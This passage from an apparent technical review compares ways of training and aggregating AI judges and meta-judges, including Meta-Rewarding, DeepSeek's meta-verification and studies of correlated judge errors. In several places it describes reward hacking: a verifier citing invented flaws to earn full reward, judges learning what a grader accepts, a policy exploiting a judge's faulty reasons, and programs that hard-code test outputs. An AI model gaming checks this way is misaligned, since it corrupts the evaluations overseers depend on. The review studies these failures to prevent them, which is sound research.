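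Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from comparisons alone. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a hidden quality score and makes the better text more likely to win a comparison. BT-σ adds a reliability parameter for each judge and fits it together with the quality scores. It consistently beat plain averaging on several benchmarks for generated text. The estimated reliabilities also matched how consistent each judge was, for instance whether a judge that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. The method needs many comparisons among the same texts, so it suits ranking a set of summaries better than deciding a single pair.

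These weights don't change the vote when all ten samples come from one judge, because every sample gets the same weight. Even with different judges, one weight per judge may be too coarse. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on records of agents operating computers, found that in 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool was right. Yet a vote of the best three was only about a point better than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same hard cases. A useful weight would have to change from case to case, as the meta reward model's ratings do.

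The judge's probabilities give a weight for each sample without another model call. Liu and colleagues tested this with a judge that picks one of two answers. Weighting eight votes by the probability of the chosen answer raised the average from 67.6 to 68.1. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies the idea to scores. It computes each judge's expected rating from the probabilities the judge gives to the possible ratings, and gives confident judges more weight in the average. Such weights help only if a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

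### Learning from human critiques

Trained critique scorers address a weakness in DeepSeek's labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), MetaRM learns from human-written critiques to score the reasoning as well as the verdict, so it can rate one rationale above another that reaches the same verdict. The Meta-Critic in *EnGRICH* (2026) takes general criteria from human critiques and applies them to cases that have only a preference label. Both scorers supply rewards for training the judge. EnGRICH's judge then runs without the scorer, so the scorer adds no compute per verdict. A scorer like MetaRM could also filter votes and drop rationales that reach the right verdict by luck.

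## Using a meta-judge to train the judge

A meta-judge used as a filter has to run on every case, but one used to choose training data is no longer needed once the judge is trained. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wu and colleagues at Meta and two American universities, introduced this second use in July 2024.

### One model in three roles

Wu and colleagues built on an earlier method, Self-Rewarding, in which a language model answers prompts, scores its own answers, and trains on the best and worst of them. They suspected that this method stalls because the model gets better at answering but not at judging. They gave the same model a third role, comparing its own judgments as a meta-judge.

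Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers that people had ranked, to teach it to judge, and used no human labels after that. Training ran for four rounds. In each round the model took 5,000 prompts, wrote seven answers to each, and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point rubric, with a short rationale each time. The average of the 11 scores became the answer's reward. They used the meta-judge only to select examples for training the judge, not to compute the reward.

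Both roles learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two texts written for the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. For the answering role, the program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Because the judge tends to score long answers higher, the program can use the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the high-scoring one.

For the judging role, the program starts with the answer whose 11 scores vary most. If an answer got both 2s and 5s, some of its judgments must be wrong, whereas the judgments of an answer that got a 4 every time differ little in accuracy. The meta-judge reads two judgments of the chosen answer at a time, with the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and explains which judgment is more accurate. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge sees each pair in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons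 per answer and up to 550,000 per round.

The program also gives less weight to wins from the position that the meta-judge favors. Suppose the judgment shown first wins 60 comparisons and the one shown second wins 40. A win from first position then counts 40/100 = 0.4, and a win from second position counts 0.6. A judgment that beats another in both orders gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the other gets 0. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment both times, each gets 0.4. When both comparisons produce a winner, the weights therefore never change which judgment wins a pair, because swapping the order has already cancelled the bias. They only set how much a pair with contradictory results counts in the next step.

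In that step, the program turns the results into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. If judgments m and n have ratings εₘ and εₙ, the predicted chance that m beats n is

e^(εₘ − εₙ) / (1 + e^(εₘ − εₙ)),

so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. The program finds the ratings that make the weighted results most likely, and the judgments with the highest and lowest ratings become a training pair. The meta-judge also favored long judgments, so the program dropped any pair whose winner exceeded a length limit, which was 1,100 (presumably characters) in the first round and 1,000 in the second.

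### Better answers, but not a clearly better judge

Wu and colleagues trained the model as a judge only in rounds one and two. In rounds three and four, they trained it only on its scored answers. They compared this model with a Self-Rewarding model that had the same starting point and a similar length correction but no meta-judge.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 compares each of the model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The table gives the model's win rate after that correction and how often the judge agreed with human rankings of answers to 190 other prompts.

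| Stage | Win rate, no meta-judge (%) | Win rate, with meta-judge (%) | Human agreement, no meta-judge (%) | Human agreement, with meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| After fine-tuning as a judge | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

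Self-Rewarding alone raised the win rate from 22.9% to 35.5%, and the meta-judge added about four points. That gain was under one point after round three and reached four points in round four, two rounds after the judge was last trained. If each question counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of each rate is about 1.7 points, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions that GPT-4 also grades, the win rate was 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

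The judge's agreement with people fell by more than five points in round one, rose by nearly nine in round two, and ended at 63.0%, where it had started. The round-two score is the best in the table, but swings of that size on 190 prompts are partly noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline after round two to the growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written answers in the test.

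They also compared the judge with GPT-4 on pairs of answers from the original model. The published percentages are consistent with 168 pairs. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 87 of them, disagreed on 67 and gave equal scores on 14. After four rounds with the meta-judge, it agreed on 78, disagreed on 53 and tied on 37. Counting a tie as half an agreement, that is a gain of 2.5 pairs. The Self-Rewarding judge lost five pairs by the same count, so the meta-judge may have prevented some decline.

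The extra ties matter for training because the model learns nothing from comparing two answers with the same score. If a judge gives six of eight answers 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) treats the tie rate as a measure of a judge's usefulness, separate from its accuracy.

### What the meta-judge taught

The ties probably come from a change in the judge's scores. In round one, the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time. In round two it did so 98% of the time, so always picking the higher score would have produced almost the same choices. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. It also began to give fractional scores such as 4.5 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole numbers. Wu and colleagues point out that fractional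 scores can separate answers more finely, but on the GPT-4 pairs the bunching of scores near 5 seems to have had a bigger effect.

Position bias also grew. When two judgments had the same score, the meta-judge chose the one shown first 48% of the time in round one and 88% in round two. With a bias that strong, swapping the order turns most comparisons into draws, which is fair to both judgments but doesn't show which is better. Wu and colleagues say this bias prevented further improvement in round three.

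Training with a meta-judge might help even without outside labels. It could make the judge apply the rubric more consistently, so that an answer gets the same score on every run. Averaging 11 scores already removes much of that variation, so this would mainly make single judgments more reliable. Training could also improve the judge's reasoning, if the model recognises good rationales more reliably than it writes them. In the jacket example, if the meta-judge rates the sound calculation higher, training could make that calculation the most common one, and the chance of a right verdict on similar cases might pass 50%. If the meta-judge rates the wrong calculation higher, training makes the error more common, and the procedure would not detect it.

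The results don't show which of these happened. The paper doesn't report how much the 11 scores varied before and after training, which would measure consistency directly. The meta-judge's round-two choices followed the scores so closely that they can't have taught the judge much about reasoning. And because GPT-4 graded the answers, a model that moved closer to GPT-4's preferences would look better whether or not it judged better. The experiment is fair evidence that a meta-judge can supply a useful training signal, but weak evidence that it produces a better judge.

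Silva and colleagues describe Self-Rationalization, a 2024 method that samples several judgments of the same case and chooses among them using the known correct score, a meta-judge's ranking, or the majority score. If it uses the majority score, the judge learns to agree with its own vote. This may save the computation needed for voting, but it also teaches the judge the wrong answer wherever the majority is wrong. Known scores can correct those cases if at least one sample is right.

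### Rewarding a verifier for real flaws

Training a judge to match labelled verdicts doesn't check its reasons. DeepSeek met this problem when it trained a model to verify maths proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it has a fatal one. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

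Under that reward, the verifier can report a nonexistent flaw in a bad proof and still get the maximum. If the experts gave a proof 0 because of a gap in step 4, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, even if the only flaw it reports is a mistake in step 2 that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore added *meta-verification*, which checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score.

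To build the checker, mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings. The verifier's new reward is a product,

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output has the right layout, R_score is the old reward for the score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The invented mistake in step 2 now earns 0, because R_meta is 0 when every alleged flaw is false. An analysis that mixes real and false flaws earns at most half.

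The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that the verifier reports. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. R_score is supposed to penalize such misses, because a verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1 gets a score reward of 0. But a verifier that finds only one of three fatal flaws can still earn the full reward.

Adding meta-verification to the reward raised the average quality rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, but the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The gain in quality is somewhat uncertain, because the verifier trained on the meta-verifier's ratings and may have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. But the meta-verifier learned from expert ratings, which makes it a more independent check than Llama's meta-judge, which had the same weights as its judge.

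Better reasons also let DeepSeek label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and several meta-verification runs then vote on whether each analysis that reports a flaw is valid. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels matched expert judgment well but give no agreement rate.

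The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to DeepSeek's own experts. It worked on up to 64 proofs per problem at a time, with 64 analyses of each. There is no comparison run without meta-verification, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

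### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Most developers still train judges on the verdict alone, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). Several 2026 papers directly compare that approach with training that also rewards the rationale, a comparison that *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the judge only if its verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts its rationale. The meta-judge compares the rationale with a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro, which often had the correct verdict in its prompt. For example, if the reference bases its verdict on an answer's kindness to an upset user, the meta-judge rejects a rationale that bases the same verdict on the answer's bullet points.

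Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict came with a wrong rationale. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, this happened 40.0% of the time before training, 46.9% after training on verdicts alone, and 29.2% after training on both verdicts and rationales. Verdict-only training also worsened this model's rationales on the other two test sets, but made little difference to the smaller Qwen3-8B. The measure may partly reflect resemblance to Gemini, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and also checked the rationales in the tests. When Gemini's own verdicts were correct, their rationales failed the check only 2 to 6% of the time, less often than any other model's.

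In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce DeCert, a method that rates rationales without references. It splits a rationale into separate claims and rates whether the claims are true and follow from one another, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the claims that hold up support the verdict. The overall rating is the cube root of the product of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall rating zero.

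DeCert then combines this rating Q with the verdict label O (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong) in the score (O + λQ)/(1 + λ). Because λ lies between 0 and 1, a right verdict with a poor rationale always ranks above a wrong verdict with a good one. If all eight sampled verdicts on a case are right, the best and worst rationales form a training pair as long as their ratings differ enough. In the jacket case, a rationale that divides 80 by 0.8 would score higher than one that gives A's shorter length as the reason to choose it.

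Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, also work with proofs. Their meta-judge is given an expert's analysis of each proof and rates how well the verifier's analysis matches it. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of training by verdict accuracy, or by balanced F1 for the proofs.

| Study | Base model | Test | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
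|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| | | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| | | PPE Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | | PPE Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Sun and colleagues (DeCert) | Llama 3.1 8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| | | JudgeBench, both orders | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
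| | | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Kong and colleagues | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 94 held-out proofs | 66.4 | 69.0 |

Rewarding the rationale almost never lowered accuracy, but the gains were modest. In Lai and colleagues' tests, five of the six differences were under one point, even though the rationales had improved a lot. DeCert gained about three or four points on every test, which on JudgeBench amounts to 12 to 13 pairs. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because about 3,000 of its 8,000 training pairs came from cases where every verdict was right, and verdict-only training can't use those cases.

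Kong and colleagues' gain of 2.6 points corresponds to only a few proofs, and other changes to their training raised the score more. Adding harder expert-labeled examples and then more correct proofs raised it from 69.0 to 79.1. Accepting a proof only if eight separate runs all accepted it raised the score to 82.1. This last step is a unanimous vote and needs no meta-judge.

These methods differ from Meta-Rewarding in having outside information, at least a label for the verdict. Without reliable information, a meta-judge can be exploited by the judge it trains. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point about verifiers that check whether an image matches its description. When another model grades the verifier's written explanations, the verifier can learn to write what that model rewards. They instead had the verifier draw a box around the error and used a simple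 rule to measure its overlap with the correct box. Training with boxes worked as well as training with explanations graded by a small language model, with accuracy of 66.1% against 66.2% for one verifier and 67.1% against 67.0% for another.

Zhang and colleagues also question multiplying the two rewards, as DeepSeek does. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does the same with a rating of how well the judge's reasons match human ones. When the rewards are multiplied, the judge gets no feedback on its reasons if its verdict is wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the judge to give a verdict and locate the error as separate tasks, which raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 points. However, a judge trained this way can earn credit for a good explanation without connecting it to a verdict, which multiplying the rewards prevents.

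A judge with sounder reasons may be better for training other models, even if its verdicts are no more accurate. Lai and colleagues trained the same small model with two judges of nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The model improved with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its measured quality collapsed while its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, and Lai and colleagues argue that the model learned to exploit those wrong reasons. The experiment can't prove that the reasons caused the collapse, because it compared only two judges and they also differ in other ways.

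## Errors that the judge and the meta-judge share

A judge's wrong reasons can also mislead the meta-judge that reads them. Some evidence supports each of the two accounts of what a meta-judge does with a set of rationales.

One possible explanation is that a model can judge better after reading several samples. The judge writes each sample without access to the others, so no sample contains the whole argument. In the jacket case, the meta-judge reads the sound calculation beside the faulty one and can test both. Comparing two arguments may take less skill than coming up with the better one, so a model could succeed as a meta-judge on a case where it usually fails as a judge.

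The other explanation is that the meta-judge accepts whatever misled the judge. If the same model does both jobs, a step that looked right when it wrote the rationale will probably look right when it reads the rationale.

### Which errors a reader can correct

Each account fits some errors better than others. If nine of the ten jacket samples choose A and one misreads the discount as 25%, the error is a random slip that the vote already removes. In the original 7–3 split, more votes can't help, but a meta-judge can still find the right verdict because three samples contain the reasoning for it. If all ten samples add back the $16, none reaches the right verdict, so a vote returns B, and so does a meta-judge that picks among the samples. A meta-judge could work out the price afresh, but it would be the same model that got the question wrong in all ten samples.

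The last group made up more than half of the wrong majorities in both Ma and Zhang's maths data and the reconstructed rubric data.

### The 75 pairs that RTLC still got wrong

Morandi sorted RTLC's 75 remaining errors on JudgeBench by hand into four groups of roughly equal size.

| Group | Why the judge fails | Did rereading help? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that hard-codes test outputs | One program returns the expected outputs for the visible tests without computing them, and the judge reads the code but doesn't run it | No, all ten samples make the same mistake |
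| Brittle steps in maths | The solution needs one particular substitution or identity, and most samples make the same confident wrong one | Sometimes, but not reliably |
| Unknown facts | The verdict depends on a fact, such as a court decision or a year, that the model doesn't know well enough to override its first guess | No, the samples offer no new source for the fact |
| Longer or more polished answers | The judge prefers the better-presented answer even when its content is wrong | No, the critic has the same preference |

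Only the maths group resembles the 7–3 jacket case, because a few samples may avoid the wrong substitution and the critic can then compare the two versions of the step. In the coding group, the critic reads ten descriptions of a program that nobody has run. In the last group, the critic is the same model as the judge and shares its bias towards length, which Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge also had.

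The sorting can be used to estimate how much a better reader could gain. Morandi reports that all ten samples also share the mistake in the polished-answer group. If so, about 38 pairs have no right sample, and a perfect reader could score at most about 89%, compared with the critic's 78.6%. These figures are rough because the paper gives only approximate shares, and five of the 75 errors are replies without a usable verdict, which don't belong in any of the groups. The coding group would contain about 19 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, which seems a lot for programs that cheat on their tests, so the label may cover other coding mistakes too.

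Morandi expects that using a different model as the critic would improve the current pipeline more than any other addition, but didn't test this. Whether it would help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of shared mistakes is φ (phi), the correlation between two judges' errors. If each judge is wrong on a share p of cases, and both are wrong together on a share b, then

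φ = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of the same 100 cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors, φ, is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

Correlation makes extra votes less valuable. The variance of an average of k independent votes shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If the average correlation between pairs of votes is φ̄, it shrinks only in proportion to (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore

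n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

With φ̄ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent votes and ten are worth 1.8. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ̄, which is two votes here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The right answer on these three sets is the most common choice among 100 human annotators. The fourth column gives the panel's simulated score if each judge kept its own error rates but the errors were independent among items of similar difficulty.

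| Test set | Best single judge (%) | Majority of nine (%) | Majority if errors were independent (%) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

Nine judges were worth about two independent votes on every test. The panel did no better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other tests, although a developer would need labelled cases to know which member is best. When all nine agreed on the label for an MNLI item, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

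Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, which on MNLI averaged 0.39 for models from different families and about 0.44 for models from the same one. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy by nearly three points. Kohli takes this as a sign that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

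*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. When both models were wrong, pairs of accurate models agreed more often than pairs of weak ones. The strongest available critic may therefore fail on the same cases as an already strong judge.

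### What the effective number leaves out

A low effective number of votes shows that extra votes add almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether a reader could beat the vote. In the earlier worked example of easy and hard cases, the nine samples were independent on each case. Their errors cluster on the hard cases, which gives them a correlation of 0.43 across the whole set, so the nine samples are equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. A perfect reader would still have beaten the majority vote by 17 points.

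The majority of Kohli's nine-judge MNLI panel was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of those. On the other 229, or 82%, at least one judge was right. That is about twice the share in the two sets of repeated samples from a single model. Some of those right votes were probably luck, because there are only three labels and people often disagree about the right one. Still, a mixed panel may give a reader more correct minority votes to find than ten samples from one judge.

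Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that better aggregation can't solve it. The experiments support this for rules that weight the votes. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three sets. Weighting based on the correlations recovered about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than the plain vote on AlphaNLI. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It derives two rules that account for differences and correlations between models, and both beat the standard baselines on every dataset tested. None of these rules uses the judges' reasons, and Kohli's main experiment had none to use because the judges answered in one word.

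In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though lucky guesses inflate that figure. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a meta-judge reading their rationales would face several models arguing for the same plausible wrong answer.

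### When the reader follows the crowd

In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models discussed 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The lone model was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%, and choosing its answer in all 175 would raise accuracy by 10 points. But a reader has to recognise which minorities to trust, because the majority could have been right in as many as 511 of the splits, and always siding with the minority would do far more harm than good.

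*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can do this. Several small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families answered questions in four discussion formats. Yang and colleagues then combined the answers with a majority vote, an ordinary judge model or a system they call AgentAuditor. The table gives accuracy averaged over two sets of competition maths questions, one of school maths and one of general knowledge.

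| Discussion format | Majority vote (%) | Judge model (%) | AgentAuditor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| DyLan | 56.0 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| AgentPrune | 56.1 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

The judge model did no better than counting votes, but AgentAuditor gained about three points by narrowing what the auditor looks at. It breaks each solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, so solutions share a path until they disagree. At each fork, the auditor sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and picks the branch with better support. In the jacket case, the fork would come right after the statement that the sale price is $80. One branch would divide by 0.8 and the other would take 20% of 80.

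When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on the school maths set and 82% of the time on AMC, one of the competition sets. The AMC result may come from as few as 11 questions, since 9 right out of 11 would give the published 81.82%.

The result doesn't show that localised reading is enough alone, because Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on labelled data. They found that an untrained model tends to prefer a branch with many supporters even when its evidence is weaker. To counter this, they built training examples from questions with known answers, in which the right branch sometimes had more supporters and sometimes fewer, so the auditor had to learn from the steps instead of the number of supporters. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to train a model that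 combines solutions.

Telling a model to get the answer right seems to do little. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) had models revise their answers after reading other models' solutions. One version of the prompt promised a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It didn't significantly reduce the number of models that abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and in many cases the number rose. A synthesis call is in a similar position, except that it has no earlier answer of its own to defend. Prompting it to check a specific step might work better than only stressing correctness, but this experiment didn't test that.

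More rationales can also make the meta-judge less accurate. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) had one model attempt hard questions using four strategies, then combined the results in a final call. Dropping the strategies that suited a subject poorly raised accuracy while cutting token use by up to 85%. They attribute the gain in accuracy to less interference from bad arguments in the final call.

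### Does debate correct errors or spread them?

In a debate, judges read one another's rationales and revise their verdicts, so each judge also acts as a meta-judge. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that debate beats a majority vote over the initial verdicts in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*.

In their model, each judge weighs several possible interpretations of the task, called concepts. Its belief in a concept is proportional to the product of the concept's prior probability, how well the concept fits the task, and the probability that the concept would produce the responses the judge has read. The proof assumes that the true concept leads to right answers more often than any other, that it fits the task best, and that no judge rules it out in advance. It also assumes that responses are independent given the concept, and that at least one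 starting response comes from the true concept.

These last two assumptions exclude much of the problem. RTLC's coding errors, where all ten samples make the same mistake, violate the requirement of a good starting response. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that judges with shared biases violate independence.

Even when the assumptions hold, a large wrong majority is hard to overcome. In the jacket case, let the true concept be "the discount applies to the original price" and the false one "the discount applies to the sale price". Suppose a rationale for A is twice as likely under the true concept as under the false one, and the reverse holds for B. Seven rationales for B and three for A then multiply the odds in favour of the false concept by 2⁷/2³ = 16. A judge that updates as the model describes will end up favouring the true concept only if its own reading of the question favoured it by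 more than 16 to 1. The assumptions require the question to favour the true concept but set no minimum margin, so they seem too weak to guarantee the theorem's conclusion.

Hu and colleagues had seven copies of one model debate for up to ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and test set, debate beat the majority vote in 15, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, and most differences were smaller than the standard errors. On JudgeBench, debate changed accuracy by −1.9 to +2.1 points, depending on the model. The largest change was Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally the strongest model, gained on all six test sets, by 2.1 points on average. Debate may therefore help capable judges more than weak ones, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

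On JudgeBench, the number of judges with the right verdict varied widely at the start. After two rounds of debate, usually either all seven were right or none were. When debate turns a split into a wrong consensus, the correct minority disappears, so a developer who plans to use a meta-judge after a debate should keep the original samples.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on whether a student's solution was correct, and gave the judge the right answer for reference. The best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best of the ten possible three-judge votes among the top five models scored 89.61%, 0.06 points higher. They also found that debate made judging worse.

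In the debates run by Laddha and colleagues, three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another for up to five rounds, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The best debate among copies of one model scored 87.04%, against 87.81% for the same model alone. The best debate among different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues argue that a one-word verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that is right. But they compared each debate with the team's strongest member, and the best votes came from different teams, so the results don't show how each team would have done with a simple vote. For the mixed teams, a vote might also have scored below the strongest member.

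*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorts 100 failed debates by cause. In 65 of them, the models reinforced one another's false assumptions. In 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. A better meta-judge could have helped with those 17, and possibly with cases in which a model gave up a right answer to join the others. It would have had much less correct reasoning to draw on in the 65. These debates were about answers to questions, so the proportions could differ for judges. But the figures fit Wen and colleagues' finding that models critiquing critiques usually followed two inputs that agreed, even when both were wrong.

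### Adding information that the samples lack

A meta-judge can correct an error that every sample makes only if it has something the samples lack. The options are a different model, a program that runs the code, a search tool, a trusted answer, or labels from people.

A different model helps more when its errors are less correlated with the judge's, as measured by φ. On MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each wrong on about 32% of the items. Their φ was 0.60, and Gemini was wrong on about 74% of the items that Claude got wrong. For a pair with the same error rates and a φ of 0.16, the lowest that Kohli found, that figure would be about 43%, so the second model would be right on more than half of the first one's errors. A developer with a few hundred labelled cases can calculate this for each candidate, which is safer than assuming that a model from another company will be different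 enough.

Measured gains from a second model are mixed. In Ma and Zhang's side experiment, the larger model helped on one set of questions and hurt on another.

A cheaper option is to vary the method instead of the model. Kankariya and Arık used the same model to run a debate, a planner, a wide search and plain step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, they credit the wide search with solving 14% of tasks that the other three missed, although it was weaker on average. Morandi proposes a similar approach for judging, with a second critic that argues for each verdict the majority rejected. Preliminary internal experiments suggested a gain of one or two points on hard pairs. Since this critic is given no new facts, it could help only where some sample already has the right verdict.

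Running a program on an input its author hasn't seen will expose hard-coded outputs, however convincing the code looks. Morandi expects that a critic with a Python sandbox or web search could correct most of the coding and factual errors, but hasn't tried it. For maths, Ma and Zhang found that eight programs raised accuracy nearly three times as much as eight more written solutions. The same model wrote the programs, so they could repeat its misunderstanding of a question, but not its arithmetic mistakes.

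Search can supply facts the model doesn't know. Kankariya and Arık's system scored 49.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and 55.3% on its open-book version. The gap is a rough estimate of how much outside sources can help a system answer questions. It doesn't measure how much they help a judge, and the two versions may differ in other ways. A judge must also decide which source to trust, and a page that repeats a common error would make its judgment worse.

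**A reference answer**, where one exists, has by far the largest effect of these. It took DeepSeek's judge from about 60% to over 90% on checkable answers. Reference answers may also explain how models as small as those in *SLMJURY* reached nearly 90%, since comparing a solution with a known answer is much easier than judging it unaided. But many cases that need a judge have no reference answer, and a reference written by another model carries over that model's errors.

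Labelled cases can correct a bias that all the judges share, even though they contain no information about any new case. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and all 14 judged whether the feedback was valid. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote can't fix this, because most of the judges approve nearly all the feedback.

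AICET estimated how often each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in those estimates reached 17.6 percentage points without an ensemble. Majority voting reduced it to 14.8, and rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8. The four-objection rule uses the same votes as majority voting, but it works only because the developers knew that the judges were too lenient, which they needed human labels to find out. If the judges had been too strict, the rule would have made the estimates worse.

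AICET then used five sets of human-labelled feedback to estimate how often each judge approves valid and invalid feedback, and corrected for both rates. This reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, and the labelling took about 200 hours. The correction can help a developer estimate how good a model is overall, but it can't identify which of two pieces of feedback is wrong if every judge approved both.

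## Testing a meta-judge against voting at equal cost

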